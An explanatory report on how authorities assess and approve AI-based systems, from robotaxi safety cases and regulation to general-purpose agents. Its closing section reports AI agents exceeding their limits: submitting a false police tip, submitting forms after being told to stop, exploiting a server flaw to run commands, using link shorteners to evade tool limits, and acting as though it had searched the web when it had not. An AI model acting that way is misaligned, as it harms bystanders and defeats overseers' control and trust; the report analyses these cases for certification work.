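The assessor starts by looking for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the support for it. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. If the log has 412 exits for rain and the car slowed in time in only 409 of them, the other three rebut the claim about slowing down. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim. A rain sensor that reads too low undercuts the log, because the log would omit the exits that the car failed to notice.

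A defeater can also come from a gap between the claims. In the heavy-rain case, the car has five seconds to slow down after the rain passes the limit. Until then it may be driving at 40 mph and need 49 metres to stop, but the applicant has shown only that the radar detects water from 30 metres. The car could therefore drive into a flood even if all four claims about listed conditions were true. Slowing down earlier, when the rain reaches 7 mm per hour, would probably remove most of this risk. If the applicant can neither fix nor refute a defeater, it becomes a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that whoever approves the system then has to accept that risk.

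For each piece of evidence, the assessor asks whether it would have looked different if the claim were false. Bayes' rule turns the question into arithmetic:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose the applicant cites a month in which the radar reported no deep water. Because deep water is rare, a working radar has a 90% chance of reporting none in a month, while a radar that cannot detect water is certain to report none. The likelihood ratio is 0.9, so the month counts slightly against the radar. If a working radar passes a test on a flooded track 99% of the time and a bad one passes 5% of the time, a pass has a ratio of about 20 and is strong evidence that the radar works.

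Next, the assessor checks whether pieces of evidence share a weakness. To support the claim about stopping, the applicant submits two simulation campaigns, one that tests random wet-road stops and one that searches for failures. Different teams ran them on the same simulator. Suppose the assessor starts out 50% sure that the claim is true and 90% sure that the simulator models wet grip accurately. If the simulator is accurate, a false claim has an independent 5% chance of passing each campaign. If the simulated road has too much grip, a false claim always passes both. A true claim passes both in either case.

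| Evidence | Chance of passing if the claim is false | Odds multiplied by | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One campaign | 14.5% | 6.9 | 87.3% |
| Two campaigns, unrelated simulators | 2.1% | 48 | 97.9% |
| Two campaigns, same simulator | 10.2% | 9.8 | 90.7% |
| Any number of campaigns, same simulator | At least 10% | At most 10 | At most 90.9% |

With the shared simulator, the chance of a false pass in both campaigns is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 1, or about 10.2%. Measured in log-odds, which add for independent evidence, the two campaigns provide about 1.2 times as much evidence as one. A third would add almost nothing. If braking tests on a real wet road instead raised the assessor's trust in the simulator from 90% to 99%, the two existing campaigns would give 98.8% confidence.

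The same check applies across branches. The tests with secret water sources and the listed branch both depend on the radar, so a radar fault could invalidate both.

Finally, the assessor picks some of the figures in the case and traces them back to the raw records, including discarded runs. Claims that summarise a long document deserve priority. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) passes on a warning about such claims from Tim Kelly, who helped to develop GSN. A claim that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated may point to a hazard log in which the position is much less simple.

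### Whether confidence can have a number

Those percentages came from invented inputs, and researchers have long disputed whether percentages from real inputs would be any better. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. Five use Bayesian networks, which link the probabilities of related statements. Six use theories that treat uncertainty separately from disbelief, and one uses a weighted average. Most were supported only by an example with a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway found that nine of the twelve gave implausible results in some cases, and concluded that such methods need further validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

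A formula for confidence can give the wrong result. One of the Bayesian methods calculates confidence in a computation as a weighted average of confidence in its specification and confidence in the proof that the software meets that specification. With equal weights, a perfect proof of a completely wrong specification would get middling confidence when it should get none.

There is a safer rule for a claim that needs several others to be true. If dᵢ is the doubt about claim i, the doubt that the separate claims contribute to the top claim satisfies

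largest dᵢ ≤ total doubt ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

If the top claim in the heavy-rain case needs all seven claims and each has 5% doubt, the total doubt is between 5% and 35%, however the doubts are related. If they are independent, it is about 30%. To guarantee 95% confidence in the top claim, the applicant would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven. Any doubt about whether the seven together imply the top claim would add to the total. Overlap lowers the total here because a single fault, such as a bad radar, accounts for several doubts. With the simulator, overlap increased the doubt because the second campaign was supposed to catch what the first had missed.

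Other proposals avoid probabilities. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes counting resolved defeaters, or doubts about the case, so that 9|10 means the applicant has resolved nine out of ten. But the remaining doubt may concern a fatal hazard, and an applicant could improve the count by listing trivial doubts and resolving them. Diemert and Weber (2025), in *Certus*, let engineers express confidence in words, which their software represents as ranges with blurred edges. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed the Assurance 2.0 approach, hold that no single measurement can express confidence.

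Rushby (2017) nevertheless sees a reason to want numbers. DO-178C has 71 objectives for the most critical aircraft software and 26 for level D. If meeting 71 makes a compelling case, meeting 26 must make a weaker one, and nobody can say by how much. Numbers are probably most useful to an authority for finding out which doubts matter most. The simulator calculation showed that braking tests were worth more than a third campaign. That result would hold for a wide range of starting figures, so it deserves much more trust than the 98.8% itself.

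### The Nimrod and the problem of favourable evidence

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case that had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, according to extracts from the official review in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books).

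Charles Haddon-Cave led that review and published it in 2009. He later described how the manufacturers wrote the safety case without involving the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. About 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly dealt with when officials signed off the case during a PowerPoint session. The review found that people widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. But age, modifications and heavier use had changed the aircraft and its work over that time, so its record was weaker evidence than it seemed.

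Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases tended to be "self-fulfilling prophesies", because the people writing them set out to show that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) reports a similar criticism from Nancy Leveson, who developed the hazard analysis method STPA. People who have to argue for a conclusion look for evidence that supports it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it may be impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

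One reply is that the Nimrod's safety case was a bad use of a sound method. Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" when properly used. He recommended keeping them but making them shorter, writing them in-house with front-line staff, and renaming them "risk cases". UK MAA's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) reports that the British government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations but rejected the new name. An assessor who had traced the safety case's claims back to the Nimrod's open hazards would probably have stopped the approval. But Haddon-Cave found that audits tended to check the process instead of the substance, so authorities cannot assume that assessors will trace claims this way.

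*Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes another remedy for confirmation bias, an active search for defeaters in which people write counterclaims and whole "countercases" that argue against approval. This seems the better remedy, provided that the people who write the countercase do not depend on the applicant for pay or promotion.

### Whether safety cases make anything safer

Leveson has also written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". The comparison alone cannot show whether safety cases reduce accidents, because offshore drilling is dangerous under any rules and Britain introduced safety cases there after a disaster.

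In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found very little research on whether safety cases are worth what they cost. The main study relied on published literature and on interviews in which practitioners judged their own work. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, and no company will pay to develop the same system twice just to make a comparison. The assessment is frank, given that all three work at York, where much of the method originated.

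*Ethical Assurance* (2021) adds that the relevant accidents are too rare for good statistics and that practice varies widely between industries. If safety cases halved the accident rate, a study would need about 47 accidents without them and 24 with them, over the same amount of operation, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Observing that many airliner crashes or refinery explosions could take decades.

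Prescriptive standards tell the applicant what evidence to produce, which limits selective reporting. An applicant under DO-178C, for example, cannot leave out the coverage analysis because it looks bad. Someone other than the developer must also do the checking for 33 of the 71 objectives at the highest level. The standard's record is good too. Rushby (2016) knew of no aircraft incident caused by a fault in implementing software, but of several caused by faulty requirements. However, this record has no comparison group, and Rushby admits in *Interpretation of Assurance Case Arguments* that "we don't really know why DO-178C works", so it is hard to predict whether a similar list would work for a different technology.

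Prescriptive rules can also discourage thought. Graydon and Holloway recount that a British committee in the 1970s found that companies complied with detailed rules without thinking about risk, and that the rules were often out of date by the time they took effect. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Tracy (2014) gives the example of Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform where 167 people died in 1988. It had lifeboats, fire-resistant quarters and a system for dousing fires, but nobody had explained how these would together keep the platform safe.

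Prescriptive rules do not always keep out favourable evidence either. Another contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* criticises the industrial standard IEC 61508 for its weak requirements on software that a company claims is "proven in use". The same contributor sees no difference in how good assessors work under the two systems, and knows of companies that submit the same case for the same equipment under both.

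No list of required evidence for neural networks has a track record like DO-178C's. An authority that asks for a safety case can still prescribe part of its contents. It could require the results of every registered test run, the assessor's secret tests and an independent countercase, whether or not the applicant's argument depends on them.

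## Approving the system and keeping the approval valid

After the assessor judges the safety case, the authority must decide whether people may use the system and under what limits. At the end of 2026, the rules for that decision are close to taking effect for driverless vehicles and still in draft for aircraft. For medical devices, American regulators have issued final guidance on changes to approved systems.

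### The UN rules for driverless vehicles

In June 2026, the UN forum adopted two texts because countries check vehicles in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries with type approval, where an authority must approve a vehicle before anyone may sell it. These countries recognise one another's approvals. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers among the vehicles covered. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

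Under the rules, a manufacturer must do four things:

- run a safety management system, meaning a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks over the product's whole life, and have it audited from inside and outside the company;
- submit a safety case that shows the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk;
- support it with simulation, track tests and road tests, to which the authority may add its own;
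- monitor the vehicles in service, report safety problems and use them to update the hazard analysis.

The rules set no maximum failure rate. Sidley quotes requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". UN News reports that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. An amendment to the draft guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine what a "competent and careful" driver would do. Two manufacturers could therefore set different standards, and a country that recognises a foreign approval would have no common failure rate for comparing them. British experts have also found requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no matching provision for assessing them.

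Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July 2026 and will treat the regulation as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. If too few object, it will take effect around the end of January 2027. It will not bind a country that objects, and a country that agrees may still choose to apply it later. UN News reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month, which cannot be right for this regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the guidance on interpreting the regulation will come up for a vote in March 2027 at the earliest. The first applications may therefore arrive before the guidance does.

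Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own law. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and emergency responders, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027.

The European Union's approval rule, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), originally covered driverless vehicles in a predefined area, on a predefined route or in a car park. It defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The authority can measure that level, but rare conditions hardly affect it. A robotaxi with far fewer ordinary crashes than human drivers could count as free of unreasonable risk and still drive into floods that a careful driver would avoid.

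### Aviation's rules are still in draft

EASA published its first proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It sets out general requirements for assurance, human factors and ethics in all areas of aviation. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that a second proposal will link these requirements to the existing aviation regulations. The comment period on the first proposal closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments or published the second proposal. An overview that EASA (2026) wrote for aviation authorities that month does not list the second proposal.

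The first proposal initially restricts how critical an AI system's function may be. It also forbids safety-related systems from continuing to learn in operation. Developers must retrain them offline and introduce each new version through a documented process.

EASA is meanwhile exploring more independent systems. In June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, for which the person responsible may be in another place or absent altogether. EASA's levels differ from those used for driverless cars. The head of training at a flight school told Halldale that EASA expects to approve no such systems before 2035, nor even systems that share decisions with people.

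Industry has been writing a standard for machine learning in aviation since 2019. EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and the American standards body SAE International calls it ARP6983. They had planned to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Worked examples and other supporting documents are due in June 2027.

An earlier draft of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits the first issue to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, at assurance level C or below. An applicant whose hazard assessment calls for level A or B cannot use that issue. Reinforcement learning would have to wait for a second issue.

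Until these documents are final, applicants have to agree on an approach with the authority. EASA's overview suggests that the authority first ask about the system's purpose and limits, the human role, the data, the validation evidence and the monitoring plan. It also suggests asking what the system should not be used for.

### Full, limited, staged or refused

An authority has more choices than yes or no.

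| Decision | When it fits | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Full approval | Engineers can check the whole domain, or have enough tests in every part of it | Correct outputs at every grid point, or low failure rates in each condition |
| Approval for a narrower operational design domain (ODD) | The evidence is strong for some conditions and thin for others | Results for each condition, and tests that the system respects the new limit |
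| Staged approval | The remaining doubt concerns rare events or large fleets | Enough to limit the harm in the next stage, and a reliable record of earlier ones |
| Refusal | Tests contradict a claim, or the applicant cannot fill a serious gap | Failures that the assessor can trace, or a list of what is missing |

Staged approval lets a company collect evidence that it cannot get beforehand. Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a serious failure and the next stage adds m miles. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n, so the fleet could have this many failures in the next stage, on average:

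3m / n

If each stage adds as many miles as the fleet has already driven, the figure is always 3. Going from 1 million clean miles to the 275 million that the RAND report requires for deaths then takes about eight stages. To keep the figure at 0.3, an authority can limit each stage to a tenth of the miles already driven, which raises the number of stages to about 59. Good evidence from before the launch allows larger stages, because the true rate is then probably well below 3/n.

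Each increase in fleet size needs its own drill, because a larger fleet can have problems that a smaller one does not. In the earlier example of a power cut, most of a fleet of 800 cars got stuck because the remote staff could answer only 20 requests a minute. A fleet of 100 cars would make only 10 requests a minute and have no backlog, so years of clean driving with 100 cars would not reveal the problem. The authority should also require a minimum mileage in each important condition. Otherwise, a company could pass a stage by driving only in a dry summer.

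An authority can also make a mistake by refusing a good system. Suppose the limit is one failure per million miles and the authority requires 3 million miles without a failure. A system with a tenth of that failure rate still has a 26% chance of failing the test. If the plan instead allows one failure in 4.7 million miles, the authority has the same protection against bad systems, and the good system passes about 92% of the time. The authority has to choose the plan before the test starts, because applicants who can extend a test after each failure get extra chances to pass.

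An authority can also change its decision later. California narrowed the domain of Waymo's cars by barring them from freeways, and it suspended Cruise's permits.

### What a change does to the old evidence

A certificate applies to a particular system in particular conditions, and both change. The table shows what happens to the robotaxi's evidence if the company retrains the camera network or widens the ODD, or if the world around the car changes.

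| Earlier evidence | Retrained network | Wider ODD | Changed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Survives, except for weaknesses specific to the old network | Needs the new conditions | Needs the new hazards |
| Labelled test scenes | Survive, but the new network has to run them | Survive for the old conditions | Survive if the labels are still right |
| The network's test results, and any proofs about it | Lapse | Survive for the old conditions | Survive for scenes that mean the same as before |
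| Failure-free miles | Give only a reason for initial confidence | Survive for the old conditions | Need new weights if the conditions have changed in frequency |
| Independent braking switch | Survives | Needs checks at any new speed or grip | Needs checks if grip has changed |

Even a small retraining can void old test results, because a network uses the same weights for many different scenes. A detector with two weights shows this. Let r be how strongly the road reflects light, and let d be 1 in rain and 0 in dry weather. The detector reports standing water if its score is above 1. The score is 2r before retraining and 1.5r + 0.5d afterwards.

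| Scene | r | d | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle in the rain | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 (missed) | 1.1 (detected) |
| Burst main on a dry day | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 (detected) | 0.9 (missed) |

The developer retrained the detector to correct its error on the puddle. This worked, but the detector now misses the burst main, which it used to detect. If the test set contains many floods in the rain and none in dry weather, the test score improves despite this new error.

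A new network can therefore make fewer errors on average but fail in scenes that the old one handled correctly. Suppose the old network gets 100 of 10,000 scenes wrong, and the new one fixes 60 of these but gets 50 other scenes wrong. The new network makes 90 errors, but 50 of them are in scenes where the old evidence showed correct results. An assessor should see a list of those 50 scenes, with the conditions in each.

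After an update, rerunning stored scenes is much easier than repeating the road miles. In the example by Zhao and colleagues, an updated car needs another 19 million clean miles even if the assessor is 99% sure that the update has made it no worse. A fleet of 800 cars, each driving 12 hours a day at 25 mph, would take 79 days to cover that distance. A company that updates its software every month would never finish before the next update, so nearly all the evidence for each version has to come from repeated tests and from parts that have not changed.

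If the applicant widens the ODD without changing the network, the old test results remain valid, but the new conditions are untested. For example, if rain was divided into four intervals and the applicant adds a fifth for heavier rain, the number of combinations grows by a quarter, and none of the new ones has been tested. In practice, the applicant will often retrain the network to handle the heavier rain, which invalidates the old results.

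Changes in the world are the easiest to miss, because the software is still the version the authority approved. If a city reserves a lane for buses but leaves the old marking, the car will keep using the lane. It will also keep passing the old tests, because they still label the lane as open to cars. Somebody has to notice the new rule and correct the labels.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

A full review of every update would discourage companies from fixing faults. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, therefore lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan. *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, explains that the manufacturer can then make the changes listed in the plan without a separate authorisation for each significant one. The FDA released its final guidance on these plans in December 2024,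 and the current version dates from August 2025, according to the National Law Review.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for three parts. An invented plan for a network that finds eye disease in retinal photographs might contain these:

1. Planned changes: retrain the network to work with two new camera models.
2. Method: collect 900 photographs of diseased eyes from each new camera, retrain, and release the new version only if it detects at least 90% of them and does no worse on the old cameras.
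3. Impact: the main risk is a loss of accuracy on the old cameras, which the repeated tests should reveal.

If the new version detects 90% of the 900 diseased eyes, the 95% margin of error is about two percentage points either way, so the true share could be 88%. To check that a version is "no worse", the manufacturer should compare it with the one that the FDA originally reviewed. If the plan instead lets each version be one point worse than the one before, ten updates could lower the detection rate by ten points without breaking the plan.

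For vehicles, the Netherlands suggested in a presentation to UN experts in October 2026 that authorities regulate how a company manages its data, models, tests and changes, instead of approving each model update again. This would save a lot of work, but a sound process can still produce a bad network. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers with the same process and data, and the classifiers still behaved differently on distorted images. Auditing the process could reasonably replace some of the paperwork for an update, but not the repeated tests.

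The UN experts plan to address software updates in the next phase of their work, with proposals due by January 2029. Meanwhile, the EU rule defines an identification number for the software relevant to the approval, so an inspector can at least check which version a car is running.

### Monitoring after approval

Under the EU rule, the manufacturer collects data on how safely its vehicles perform in use (in-service monitoring) and sends part of that data to the authority (in-service reporting). The UN rules require manufacturers to report critical and significant occurrences. Connected Automated Driving describes this reporting as a feedback loop for regulators.

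This works well for fairly common failures. The fleet of 800 cars drives about 240,000 miles a day. A failure that happens once per million miles would occur about seven times a month, and the company would probably notice within a month or two if the rate doubled. A failure that happens once per 100 million miles would occur about once every 14 months, and a doubling could go unnoticed for years.

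Authorities therefore also want to count events that come before crashes, such as near misses. In October 2026, the European Commission presented the UN experts with a test of this on driving records that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and time to collision with an AUC of 0.832. These are good results, but they concern single moments of driving. The test did not measure whether a fleet with more near misses goes on to have more crashes, which is what an authority needs to know.

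The Commission has also proposed that manufacturers have an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Such a plan could have helped in San Francisco during the power cut of December 2025.

### Auditing that never stops

An annual audit can miss a fault for months. ETSI, a European standards body, has published a specification, TS 104 008, for assessing AI systems continuously. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes how it works:

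1. The company gathers all the requirements that apply to the system, from laws, standards and contracts, into one specification.
2. It links each requirement to a risk, and chooses a measurement and a threshold that software can check.
3. A trigger starts an assessment. It may be a date, a model update, a shift in the data or an unexpected drop in performance.
4. Software collects logs, test results and data samples, compares them with the thresholds and updates the system's status, with links to the evidence.
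5. The company fixes any problem, and the next assessment measures whether the fix worked.

The robotaxi's rule for slowing down in heavy rain suits this method because software can check each case. In the earlier example, the car was late in 3 of 412 cases. Continuous auditing would change the status after the first late case, before an auditor counted them.

The company can assess itself, or it can give outside auditors access to the evidence through a secure connection. A certification body can use either arrangement to keep a certificate up to date. Self-assessment is weaker because the company chooses the measurements and thresholds. An authority that relies on the method should set the important ones itself.

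Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If software tests 20 measurements every day, and each has a 5% chance of failing by bad luck, a sound system will average one false alarm a day. Requiring stronger evidence before a check fails reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real faults. The authority and the company have to agree beforehand on what happens after a failed check, which could range from an explanation within a week to taking every car off the road.

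The method covers only what someone has defined a measurement for. If a car drives through a flood without detecting it, every measurement may stay within its threshold.

### Whether approval has become an experiment on the public

Eriksson (2026) argues in *A Laboratory on the Road* that the EU's approval rule for driverless vehicles has made the public the subjects of a continuing experiment. Type approval used to rely on inspections and laboratory tests, but these cannot fully verify how an automated vehicle will behave on real roads. Regulators have responded by limiting the ODD, testing how the whole vehicle behaves in chosen scenarios rather than how its parts work, and moving more of the testing onto the road and into the period after sale. This leaves no clear point at which testing ends and use begins. Eriksson concludes that the approval process never resolves the risks but keeps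 adjusting the rules and the technology once the vehicles are on the market.

The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the UN rules on automated driving but wrote in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that they should not count as "definitive validation" of the technology. The UN rules themselves assume that manufacturers will find new hazards in service. Testing can hardly find them all beforehand, because no company can drive hundreds of millions of miles before launch.

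Regulators and industry can also point out that the alternative, human driving, injures people. Waymo's cars have had about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. That record comes from American cities and is weak evidence about other companies' cars, but it shows that learning in service need not make the roads more dangerous.

If approval is partly an experiment, staged approval can include some of the safeguards used in medical trials, such as a limit on expected harm, a rule for when to stop, independent reviewers and published results. It cannot include consent, because pedestrians cannot decline to take part. They cannot decline to share the road with learner drivers either, and legislatures have accepted that risk on everyone's behalf. Legislatures could openly do the same for driverless cars, which would be better than leaving the decision inside a technical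 regulation.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that a "black box" whose processing nobody can understand or trace is unsuitable for safety-critical uses in aviation. The association wants humans to remain the only decision-makers and sees no reason to accept less control over a system just because it is labelled AI.

Opacity makes accidents harder to investigate. Japan has raised a similar concern with the UN experts about cars in which one network does all the driving, because investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause. But banning all opaque systems would go too far. Nobody can interpret the weights of the collision-avoidance networks either, but engineers can still check the networks' advice at every grid point. The objection to opacity is much stronger for a camera network, which can't be checked this way.

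The draft aviation rules fall between these positions. They allow neural networks, but only in less critical functions and only if they don't learn in flight. That seems sensible for now. Authorities can reasonably rely on service experience to reveal failures a crew can recover from, but not failures that could destroy the aircraft the first time they happen.

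## Certifying general-purpose models and agents

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while working as an agent on live websites. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the model was assigned to generate example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them. One page had a tip form. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic reveals AI model submitted false homicide tip to police* quotes the model's entry, which mentions "someone matching the description", although the page described no suspect. The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached an investigator.

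Anthropic published its own account on 9 October. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the instructions barred steps such as logging in but did not mention submitting forms. Brinsa's *Safe, as They See It* (2026) adds that the instructions ruled out creating accounts, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. Anthropic concluded from the transcript that the model seemed to be producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone.

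A ban on submitting forms might not have been enough. In another evaluation, Anthropic told the same model to stop before the final submission, and it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. An authority would therefore face two problems that also arise with robotaxis. A list of forbidden actions is no more likely to be complete than a list of road conditions, and a system can still mishandle a listed item.

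### Which of the earlier steps carry over

A robotaxi company can specify at least a city and a top speed in its operational design domain (ODD). A general-purpose model has no written ODD because its developer sells it for programming, medical questions and any other use customers find. Customers also set the operational profile and can change it suddenly, and some deliberately look for inputs that make the model fail.

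The table compares such an agent with the same model in a narrow job. In this invented example, a shop lets the model read a customer's message and the order record. The model can then refund up to $50, refuse a refund, or pass the case to an employee.

| Step | General-purpose agent | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the conditions | A list of banned uses and actions | One task and three permitted actions |
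| Amount of testing | Bounds hold only for the mix of requests tested | Bounds hold while customers write as they did in the test |
| Coverage | No list of required combinations to count against | Engineers can count order types, languages and reasons for refunds |
| Unfamiliar data | Hard to identify, because training used much of the web | The shop can hold out its newest, unpublished messages |
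| Rare failures | Searches find examples, but rates need an assumed mix of requests | Same, with far fewer harmful outputs to look for |
| Run-time monitoring | The monitor has to judge almost any action | A short program can block everything except the three actions |
| Records | Carry over | Carry over |
| Safety case | Has to cover uses nobody has described | Covers one use |
| Changes after approval | Every new tool or permission creates a different system | The shop can fix the tools and retest after a change |

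### What narrowing the use restores

Customers can still write anything to the refund agent, but a program outside the model now limits the agent's outputs and therefore what any message can cause. This is another use of run-time assurance, and it means the shop no longer needs to know every message that could mislead the model.

Suppose employees check 3,000 randomly chosen requests and find no wrong refund. By the rule of three, at most one request in 1,000 leads to one. With 200 requests a day, the shop would lose at most $10 a day on average. Then a customer discovers a message that always produces a refund and posts it online. The next day, 1,000 people use it and the shop loses $50,000. The test could not bound this loss because none of the 3,000 requests contained such a message. If the program stops automatic refunds once they reach $3,000 in a day, the shop cannot lose more than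 that per day, whatever people write. The cap does not help customers whom the model wrongly refuses, so the shop still has to test for wrong refusals.

A list of permitted actions also fails more safely than a list of forbidden ones. If Anthropic's software had let the agent submit forms only on named practice sites, it would have blocked the false tip even if no one had thought of police forms.

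Such a limit has to withstand an agent that looks for ways around it. Search Engine Journal describes how Claude Mythos Preview, after getting an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the server and used it to run commands there. Several models used link-shortening services to get around length limits in their web-reading tools. Anthropic responded by cutting live internet access in its internal evaluations. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company also tested automatic blocking tools on the reported cases, and that they blocked all of them. This check is necessary, but it is weak evidence that the tools would block the next workaround, because the developers already knew those cases. An assessor would need to test the tools on new cases.

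### Replaying past conversations

A developer cannot write down how people will use its next model, but it can approximate this operational profile from records of how they used the last one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this is done at OpenAI. The researchers take real ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and another model checks it for misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release.

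The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of comparable cases, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming no rate would change. The worst forecast was for how often the model would use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers can probably reduce.

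A more basic limit is that simulations can miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Old conversations also contain no requests for abilities that only the new model has.

### Forecasting from the worst cases in a small sample

A test can contain more information than the number of failures. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same query may get a harmless answer 9,999 times and a harmful one once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of the harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. The rule of three treats a thousand clean answers the same whether those chances were one in a billion or one in a hundred thousand. Their method uses the difference:

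1. Measure the elicitation probability of each test query, either from the probabilities the model gives to each word or by asking many times.
2. Keep the ten highest.
3. Fit a curve that describes how the highest value grows with the number of queries.
4. Extend the curve to the number of queries expected in use.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. The curve, which comes from the statistics of extreme values, is

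−ln Q(n) = c · n^(−k)

where c and k come from the fit. Suppose one test query in 100 exceeds 10⁻⁴ and one in 1,000 exceeds 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and the curve shrinks it by another quarter for each further factor of ten, to 2.25, 1.69 and 1.27. The worst query in a million would then produce the harmful answer about 5% of the time (10^−1.27), although the worst query in the test did so only once in a thousand.

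Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with generated requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

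The method assumes that queries in deployment come from the same source as the test queries, and users who adapt their requests to the model break that assumption. It also needs someone to name the behaviour beforehand, so it could not have forecast the police tip unless somebody had thought of false tips. The forecast also depends on few measurements. In the example, lowering the top value from 0.001 to 0.0005 would reduce the forecast for a million queries from about 5% to 1.4%. The researchers tested extrapolations of up to about a thousandfold and expect longer ones to work as well. A popular model handles billions of queries a day, and an authority should want evidence closer to that scale.

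### Estimating outputs too rare to observe

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ask how likely a model is to produce one particular output when its inputs come from a precisely defined random source. They used small models with one, two or four layers. The inputs were random strings, such as fragments of code, and the output was a single token, meaning a word or part of one. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each type of input. They then tested estimation methods on tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, allowing each method only 65,536 runs.

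One approach was importance sampling, which is also used to search for rare driving failures. Here it favoured tokens that push the model towards the target output. The other approach, activation extrapolation, uses the numbers the network computes just before its output. The best version splits the numbers from each run into two uncorrelated parts, a and b, and combines every a with every b, which turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

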